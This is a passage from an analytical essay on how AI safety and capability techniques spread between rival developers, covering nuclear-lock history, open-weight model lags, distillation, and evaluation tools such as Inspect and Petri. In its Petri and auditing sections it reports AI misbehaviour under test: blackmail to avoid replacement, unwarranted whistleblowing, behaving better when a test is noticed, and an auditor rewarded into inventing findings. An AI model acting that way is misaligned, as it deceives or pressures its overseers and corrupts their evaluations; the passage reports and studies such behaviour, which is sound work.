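The pattern fits Ding's argument, but the four cases leave room for other explanations. The United States owned the technology in all four, and its rivals differed in many ways besides contact. By the 1990s Russia had decades of experience with advanced warheads, so it had less to learn from American designs than China or Pakistan did. That difference matches the worry American officials voiced about China. The cases cannot show whether contact or Russia's existing knowledge made the difference.

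Lewis recalls that in 1999, after a military coup in Pakistan, a friend of his wrote a newspaper article urging the United States to declassify basic information about the locks. The United States was evidently still withholding the kind of simple guidance it had given the Soviet Union. If simple devices are easy to share, something other than complexity must have kept officials from sharing this guidance.

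The risk of proliferation is one possible explanation, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot explain the refusal to help China. The treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and it counts a country as nuclear-armed only if it tested a weapon before 1967. That made the treaty an obstacle to helping Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, but not China, which first tested in 1964 and had the same legal status as Russia. No such treaty existed in the early 1960s, when the United States helped the Soviet Union.

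Political risk may explain more of the Chinese case. Officials who help a rival's nuclear programme can be accused of aiding an enemy. Giving Russia the same kind of help was easier to defend because the collapse of the Soviet Union had made the danger of stolen warheads obvious. In 1999 a US House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and an exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories that had begun in 1994 ended the same year. That scandal came too late, however, to have caused the refusal in the early 1990s.

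A further reason for withholding is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, as a driver might go faster when wearing a seatbelt. Suppose a lock halves the chance that any one weapon on alert goes off without authorisation. If the owner then keeps three times as many weapons on alert, the total risk rises by half. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that draws on the same cases, reports that American policymakers feared better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The fear was reasonable, since American commanders had accepted locks because locks let them spread weapons more widely. But the same reasoning would have applied to the Soviet Union, and it did not prevent sharing in that case.

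It is also unclear how much contact, and of what kind, Ding's argument requires. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, describes a long history of contact with China. A delegation of Chinese scientists spent two days at Los Alamos in July 1978. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, after he had directed the laboratory and left for a private company. Both visits took place well before the United States refused to share its locks. This history doesn't contradict Ding's argument if only contact between the engineers who design weapon controls counts, because the early visits dealt with basic physics, fusion and energy, and Los Alamos kept its classified work out of sight. But a narrower definition makes it more tempting to infer contact from the outcome, and critics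 found the same difficulty in Horowitz's concept of organisational capital.

The history also shows why governments worry about such contact. At a dinner in Washington in 1979, Agnew talked with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew also brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there transmitted shocks. Hecker still thinks the cooperation was worthwhile. He credits it with helping China build a modern system of nuclear regulation and improve the security of its nuclear materials. He also rejects the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft and imitation. Because he took part in some of this cooperation, he is well informed about it but not neutral.

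Contact may also be as much a result of good relations as a cause of them. Stanford University and Chinese agencies worked together from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as nuclear terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) traces the programme to long relationships between scientists. Those relationships did not protect official cooperation. In July 2026 the non-profit NTI (2026) reported that competition between the US and Chinese governments had derailed their official engagement on nuclear security, although experts were still meeting.

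### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues asked a similar question about AI. They judged how far cooperation between rival countries in four areas of safety research would risk pushing forward the most advanced capabilities in general, helping one rival in particular to catch up, revealing sensitive information, or giving a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

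| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

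*Protocols* are written procedures and standards, such as safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. *Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Rivals can limit the check to facts that both sides have agreed to disclose, but inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it. *Infrastructure* includes shared computers and software for safety research, which a partner could use for other purposes.

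Evaluations carry a less obvious risk, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous, and a method that does this can also improve the product. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction is useful in evaluations, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions. Tests for biological or cyber weapons may also contain specialist knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. The rating for evaluations covers these tests as well as tests for false or biased statements, which involve no such secrets.

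These ratings are the team's preliminary judgements, and they leave out interpretability tools and most training safeguards. Ding's distinction can help to classify these techniques. A filter on a model's inputs and outputs can sit outside the model, much as the first locks were added to existing weapons, and a developer could explain the principle without saying how it trained the model. A safeguard built into training is more like a lock buried inside the weapon. To explain why it works, a developer might have to describe its data and training methods, the information competitors would most like to have.

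Even a simple technique may be withheld if it works only while attackers don't know the details. Weapons designers have usually left the special signals that prevent accidental detonation unclassified, but they have published almost nothing about how the coded locks work. An AI developer might likewise publish the purpose of a misuse filter but keep its exact rules secret.

Pakistan feared a kill switch, and Bucknall and colleagues warn of a similar risk in AI. A country that helps develop verification tools could hide a flaw in them and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which weapons laboratories could hardly do with their locks.

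AI researchers in rival countries also have far more contact with each other than weapons engineers had. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. But most of those American papers have no foreign co-author, and academics who write together may know little about how the leading companies train their models.

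### The case for caution

RAND advised the United States against cooperating with China on technical matters in AI safety, mainly because safety research can also improve capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as well as to respect freedom and equality. Developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

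The commentary also applies risk compensation to AI. If Chinese organisations had more controllable models, they might use them in more dangerous settings, including military ones. Models that were somewhat safer but still unreliable could then start a crisis or cause an accident that spread beyond China's borders. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would count against almost any improvement in safety, including one that China made by itself. The argument depends on how much riskier the new uses would be, which RAND does not estimate.

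RAND acknowledges the objection that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of the same things, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The strength of this reply depends on the technique. Keeping a capability technique secret for six months might preserve a lead, whereas withholding a safeguard that has little effect on capabilities would mostly leave models less safe for six more months.

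The commentary recommends discussing less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting when RAND published its advice in January 2025, so the United States might also learn from the talks. The talks are also meant to build relationships for closer cooperation later, but this fits poorly with Ding's argument. If complex techniques pass between engineers who have learned to trust each other, years of meetings about reporting rules may do little to prepare for sharing them. Protocols, though the easiest thing to share, are also the easiest to adopt without following.

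The nuclear cases and RAND's advice concern governments, but a company deciding whether to help a competitor faces a similar choice, with antitrust law as an added constraint. If a safety technique also improves capabilities, its inventor has a reason to keep it secret, and rivals have a reason to copy it as soon as they learn of it. The inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback published it years before its commercial value was clear. A company that discovered an equally useful technique today would probably see its commercial value at once and have more reason to keep it private.

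## How fast do capability techniques spread between AI developers?

Keeping a valuable method secret seems to give an AI developer an advantage of months, but rarely years. Outsiders infer this mostly from the gap in capability between developers, which they can measure better than the spread of any single technique. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is convenient because anyone can test an open-weight model and its release date is public. This also roughly compares followers with leaders, since the most capable models have nearly always been closed.

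### How far behind are the followers?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, for the first five months of that year. The increase may mean little, because one or two releases can shift a five-month average much more than an average over nearly three years.

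A gap of four months looks inconsistent with a gap of 8 points. The top score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, so 8 points should take about 6.4 months. The mismatch arises because Epoch AI applies a more lenient test to time than to points. The gap in points is each day's top score minus the top open-weight score. For the gap in time, Epoch AI looks for the most recent date on which the leading model was not *significantly* better than today's best open-weight model. To test this, it re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. If the open-weight model beats an older leader in at least 5% of those estimates, it counts as having caught up with that leader.

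For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. But Gemini's two-point lead may disappear in some of the re-estimates. If it disappears often enough, Epoch AI counts the two models as level, and the measured gap shrinks. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average gap grew from four months to six, close to the result of the division.

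Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder for the public ones.

An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, which it selected before seeing any results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models released two months earlier, on mathematics contest problems (97% to 92%) and nearly matched it on graduate-level science questions (90% to 91%). But it scored 44% to Claude's 60% on a private test of rewriting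 software in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles.

CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method gives equal weight to five subject areas. Two of them are cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro was weak, and a different weighting would have produced a different gap.

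Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity alone are also longer than Epoch AI's general average. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open-weight models of 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores that leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the organization's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

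Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was strong at the same work and had been released without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which could bias its assessment, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

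The latest general estimate is close to Epoch AI's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

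A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers had been able to use the model through Moonshot's own service since 23 October, and counting from that date gives a gap of 52 days. Willison also noted that the model scored above Claude Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 on a different Artificial Analysis index.

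Three to four months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag on general indexes built largely on public tests. Six to eight months is more realistic for cybersecurity and for tests that developers have had less chance to practise on.

### How long leaders stay ahead

The leading closed developers overtake one another faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI measured how long each model had held first place on the group's index, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

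These figures may overstate how much faster rivals have become at catching up. GPT-4 was unusually far ahead at release, whereas later leaders have made smaller improvements on their predecessors, which are easier to match. The median is also calculated per model, and a model can lose first place to its own maker's next release rather than to a rival.

Leading developers' models can have very close scores. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (released 19 February) scored 156.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (5 March) 156.1, Meta's Muse Spark (8 April) 155.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) 156.2. The four models came out within eight weeks, and their scores differ by less than two points, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in any one score. Copying from the released models can't explain much of this similarity, because eight weeks leaves little time to study a rival's model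 and train a new one. The companies were probably working from similar knowledge with similar resources.

### Reasoning models after o1

Outsiders can track when developers adopt a technique only if its effects are visible in the finished product. The technique behind reasoning models is a good example. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out a long chain of working, and may try several approaches and correct its own mistakes. Developers teach it to do this largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Users notice the difference because the model takes longer to respond and does much better on hard mathematics.

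OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The release dates in Epoch AI's October 2025 data show how quickly other developers followed.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
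| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Mistral | Magistral Small | 10 June 2025 | 271 |

The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is for an experimental version, and the final version followed on 17 June. Some developers had shown early reasoning models before the dates in the table. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, and Google offered an experimental reasoning model in December. Developers may have reproduced the technique privately even sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic took more than five months to put reasoning in a flagship product, so if the report is true, it had the technique working in research long before that release. All the lags are longer if measured from OpenAI's own first use of the technique, because OpenAI had probably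 finished o1 some time before announcing it.

For R1, the adoption lag and the capability gap happen to be the same length. Raschka calculated that R1 was 130 days behind the closed leaders at launch, and it launched 130 days after o1-preview.

Rivals took longer to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, than they later took to match o1, even though they knew far more about how to copy GPT-3. OpenAI had published a long paper in May 2020 describing the model's design and size. The Israeli company AI21 released a model of about the same size 15 months later, in August 2021. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022 and described its performance as comparable to GPT-3's. EleutherAI, a collective founded to replicate GPT-3, built a model with only 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The Chinese model PanGu-α also appears to have been a failed attempt.

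The hard part was doing what the paper described. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The model's parameters alone fill about 350 gigabytes in a compact format, and the best AI chip on the market in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory. A developer therefore had to split the model across many chips and keep them working together for weeks, and few people had done that before.

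By the time o1 appeared, OpenAI's main rivals had large models, the chips to train them and staff who had used reinforcement learning on them, so they could add reasoning to their existing models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train and that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 in total. By those estimates, turning V3 into a reasoning model added less than a fifth to the computation.

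The comparison fits Horowitz's theory, since adding reasoning required little new money or reorganisation from rivals that already had large models. It counts against a simple version of the prediction that publication shortens the lag, since rivals copied the secret technique faster than the published one. It also does not support the prediction that lags lengthen as models become more complex. But these are only two cases, and the industry had much more money in 2024 than in 2020.

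### How a technique reaches a rival

DeepSeek published a paper on R1 along with the model's weights, so any developer could study both. Mistral released its reasoning model less than five months later. Techniques also spread from poorer developers to richer ones. DeepSeek has published new methods that reduce the computing needed to train and run models, and the leading companies read the open literature too. Publication therefore speeds up the whole field but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between the leading developers and the rest.

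How much AI companies publish about their techniques depends on their strategy, which can change quickly. The Chinese company Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models, but in 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model.

Techniques spread when researchers talk to friends at other companies or change jobs. Researchers move both to and from the leading companies, and some have left OpenAI for Mistral, for example, but higher pay draws them towards the leaders. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

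Meta is the most suggestive case. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored about 10 points below OpenAI's o3, released the same month. Meta then hired heavily for a new laboratory, and a year later its Muse Spark was less than three points behind the leading model. This recovery shows that a rich company can narrow a large gap in a year, but Meta could also afford enormous amounts of computing power, so it's unclear how much the new staff contributed.

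**Proof that something is possible.** Once one developer has shown that an idea works, others can pursue it without worrying that it is a dead end. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Its clearest example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a scientific competition in late 2020. Outsiders knew the general outline of the system but not its exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on the competition's measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team published on the same day DeepMind released the details.

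Reasoning models probably spread in a similar way. Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, which was perhaps the most valuable information they could have gotten.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, gives a follower some of the skill of a leader's model without revealing how the leader produced it. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples from its own model, R1, totalling about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smaller the Qwen model, the worse its results, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

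| Model | Active parameters | Maths contest (AIME) | Maths problems (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

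Active parameters are those a model uses for each token it produces. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest distilled model is about a twentieth of its size, yet it kept most of R1's skill. The smallest solved 84% of the standard mathematics problems but got only 34% on the science questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Distillation into a very small model can therefore preserve a high score on one test while losing much of what the larger model could do. These figures measure only skill, not whether safeguards survive distillation.

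Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach a broad set of capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be far larger on a single narrow test. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that distillation is unlikely to be enough for reasoning across many kinds of task, because models usually need large-scale trial and error of their own.

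### Anthropic's accusation

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges with the model. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the length Lambert suggested, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. The token count is an outside estimate based on Anthropic's figure, and Epoch AI's report of the accusation includes no reply from the three companies.

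Other evidence of distillation between companies is weaker. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight this deserved, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic might have trained its models on DeepSeek's outputs. The similarities could also come from a shared source, since AI-written text is now all over the internet.

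### What slows copying down

A developer that learns how a rival's technique works still needs enough chips to use it. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to close that gap, though some rent computing abroad or obtain smuggled chips.

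A follower that understands a new method at once may still have to train a new model to use it. If training takes, say, three months, the follower can't release that model any sooner, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. That delay is close to the three- or four-month gap on the general indexes. It applies to methods that change how a developer trains its largest models. A filter or test that works on a finished model doesn't require a new training run, so developers could in principle copy it much faster.

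Followers also have to find out which ideas work on their own systems. AI companies, including the followers MiniMax and Z.ai, spend most of their computing on experiments and less on the final training of the models they release. These two companies would need to experiment much less if they could take finished methods from the leaders, so copying has evidently not spared them most of the cost of research.

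Secrecy also makes copying harder. It works best when a developer withholds the model as well as the method, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. Leading companies can keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A three-month gap between released models could therefore hide a much larger gap between the models that companies use internally.

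DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence against the importance of computing power, since OpenAI may have used about ten times as much to train o1. Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative, and still concludes that better methods, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power over time. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The leaders could gain a further advantage if their most capable models speed up their research before rivals have similar models.

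### Equal scores don't prove copying

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and Alibaba released an updated version of its Qwen3 model about two weeks later. The two models scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's index, at 147.4 and 145.8. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, about a hundred times as many as the roughly 5 × 10^24 Alibaba used for Qwen3. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference.

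A follower that matches a leader's test score may have learned the leader's technique, found a different one, spent more on computing, distilled the leader's model or trained heavily for the kinds of question in the test. To date the spread of a technique, researchers therefore need either a description from the developer or a visible sign of the technique in the product.

Reasoning models left such a sign, so their adoption is unusually easy to date but perhaps not typical. Their benefit was large and public, every major developer wanted it, and most already had what they needed to build such models. Other developers took roughly four to nine months to adopt the technique, which is probably near the fast end when the inventor keeps the details secret.

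## How fast do safety evaluations spread?

A developer copying a rival's safety evaluation needs software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and adds up the scores. It also needs the test itself, meaning the questions or scenarios and the rules for marking them. For the evaluation to improve safety, the developer also needs the habit of acting on the results, for example by delaying a launch. These three things can spread at very different speeds. Birch, the imaginary company with the weekend quiz, could install Alder's testing software in an afternoon and still have nobody with the authority to stop a release.

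### Inspect

In May 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models. Later that year, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, introduced a shared collection of tests that run on the toolkit. Many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which Allaire said duplicated work and left the tests without peer review.

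With Inspect, a researcher can write a test once and run it on models from any company. Inspect saves the most time on tests of agents, which work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These tests used to take a long time to set up, but researchers can now start one from Inspect's collection with a single command. The collection opened with dozens of tests, including hacking exercises from Google DeepMind, and has since grown to more than 200.

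The best-documented users of Inspect are organisations that specialise in testing models. According to AISI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework. Apollo said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure spaces for agents to run code. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, another evaluation group, has built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself.

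Apollo's decision is strong evidence of adoption because Apollo gave up a working system, whereas an organisation that downloads a toolkit may never use it. But Apollo had less to lose than an AI developer would, because a bad evaluation result doesn't delay any Apollo product.

There is less evidence about developers. Allaire mentioned "frontier labs" among the more than 50 early contributors to Inspect but did not name them. The number of contributors has since passed 240, but AISI's later list of users names no developer. Anthropic did, however, build its auditing tool Petri on Inspect, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported. Petri came out 17 months after Inspect, so Anthropic took at most that long to adopt Inspect, and probably less.

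Inspect also covers only part of what a testing team needs. The team must have somewhere to run untrusted code, a record of its calls to each company's models, and enough chips to run the largest open-weight models. AISI found that nearly every serious team had built these from scratch and seldom wrote down how. AISI has published much of its own code and working methods as an "Engineering Playbook". The playbook turns some tacit knowledge into instructions, which should help newcomers more than companies that already have large testing teams.

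### How Petri works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate a slow kind of test, in which researchers put a model in an invented situation and see whether it misbehaves. To test by hand whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, for example, a researcher has to invent a company, write its emails, build fake software for the model to use, run the scenario and read the results. With Petri, the researcher describes the idea in a few sentences, called a seed instruction, and AI models do most of the rest.

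The *auditor* is a model that plans and runs the scenario. It writes the standing instructions for the *target*, the model under test, and plays the user. It also invents tools and makes up their output. If the target asks to search the company's inbox, the auditor writes the emails that the search finds. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. Afterwards a third model, the *judge*, reads the whole transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. Researchers can then read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

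Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models from several developers and found some odd behaviour that a fixed list of questions would probably have missed. Some models tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. It called the whole evaluation "very provisional" because 111 scenarios leave many situations untested and the auditor is itself an AI model with limited abilities.

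Models also often notice they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added a model that reviews each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends back implausible ones for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote many scenarios to include more realistic detail. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models seem to have missed them, which could partly explain better scores.

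The January version added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Any rival would object that a Claude judge might favour Claude, so for this version Anthropic ran every scenario with one auditor model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and had judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score each transcript. Each target therefore received 181 × 2 × 3 = 1,086 sets of scores.

In May 2026 Anthropic released the third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded. Anthropic said it did this because people across the industry would be more likely to trust results from a tool that no AI company controlled. The new version has an add-on that tests coding agents inside the software their customers use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes built-in support for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini coding tools, so OpenAI or Google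 could test its own product with little preparation.

### Does any rival use Petri on its own models?

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. AISI had a version before Petri's public release and later made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Academic researchers also use it. For example, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes an adapted version that compares what models say about themselves with how they behave under audit.

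There is no comparable evidence for rival developers. Anthropic's announcements name AISI and research fellows as users but no other AI company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with that model in September 2026, has a long section on alignment, for which OpenAI ran its own tests. It mentions Petri only because AISI used an internal version of it to test Astra. OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI could still have run Petri unannounced, since anyone can download it.

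Astra's case shows that a safety tool can be used on a rival's model without the rival adopting it. Anthropic invented the method, and AISI, a government institute, took it up and applied it to an OpenAI model. OpenAI only had to give AISI access to the model.

Petri is free, published in full and fairly easy to run, so cost and lack of know-how probably don't keep developers from using it. But a developer may skip Petri because it already has a similar tool rather than because it lacks interest. OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find ways to trick its models, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "adversarial auditing" as one of the company's three main approaches. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) says that leading developers increasingly rely on automated auditing before release, but the example it cites is Anthropic's.

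Rivals may also doubt that the tool is good enough. Rosu and Wang report that automated auditors often create unrealistic situations and mostly fail against models deliberately trained to resist them. Their first attempts to train a better auditor taught it to invent alarming findings, because these earned a higher reward. Their later method avoided this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and by including harmless targets so that the auditor also learned when to report nothing.

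The idea of using one model to audit another has therefore probably spread further than Petri has.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, which OpenAI (2025) called the first exercise of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models because they would have blocked parts of the tests. Anthropic used an adapted version of the auditing agents that it later developed into Petri. The two companies published their results at the same time in August.

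OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved most robustly, and the other three OpenAI models helped with misuse more readily. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

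In the exercise, OpenAI also found its private tests fairly easy to run on Claude, but the results were not strictly comparable. The two companies structure a model's instructions differently, so OpenAI left out the tests that depended on its own format. Another test used conversations that OpenAI's staff had found by searching for failures in particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on these, but it may have different weaknesses that they didn't test. A developer that copies a rival's test may therefore need to redo the search for weaknesses on its own model, which is often the step that takes the most work.

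Each company learned something from the other without handing over its tools. Anthropic had tests for situations OpenAI had paid less attention to, such as whistleblowing, and OpenAI said these tests were useful. OpenAI also said that shared testing software would make future rounds easier, and suggested government institutes as the natural suppliers. There is little sign of a second round. A year later, the outside testers OpenAI named in the alignment section for GPT-6 Astra were AISI and Apollo Research.

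### Tests that companies keep to themselves

Most of the documented sharing involves software, while developers keep many of their tests private. Anthropic is more open than most, but it also withholds many of its tests. The public version of its auditing tool, *Petri 2.0*, came with 181 scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the company's internal audit draws on about 1,150, roughly six times as many.

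Some tests would be hard to share even if a company wanted to. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given a coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, then had Astra carry out that step while another model simulated the replies from files and programs. A judge model was used to distinguish the simulations from the originals, and it mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This test is probably more realistic than an invented scenario, but it is made of OpenAI's internal work. A rival could copy the method if it had enough records of its own.

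Interviews suggest that private testing is common. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, policy and product development in the United States. Many of those outside academia found public benchmarks too far removed from how people would use their models, and were building their own. One interviewee who worked on safety tests said public ones didn't fit because the employer based its definition of safety on company policy.

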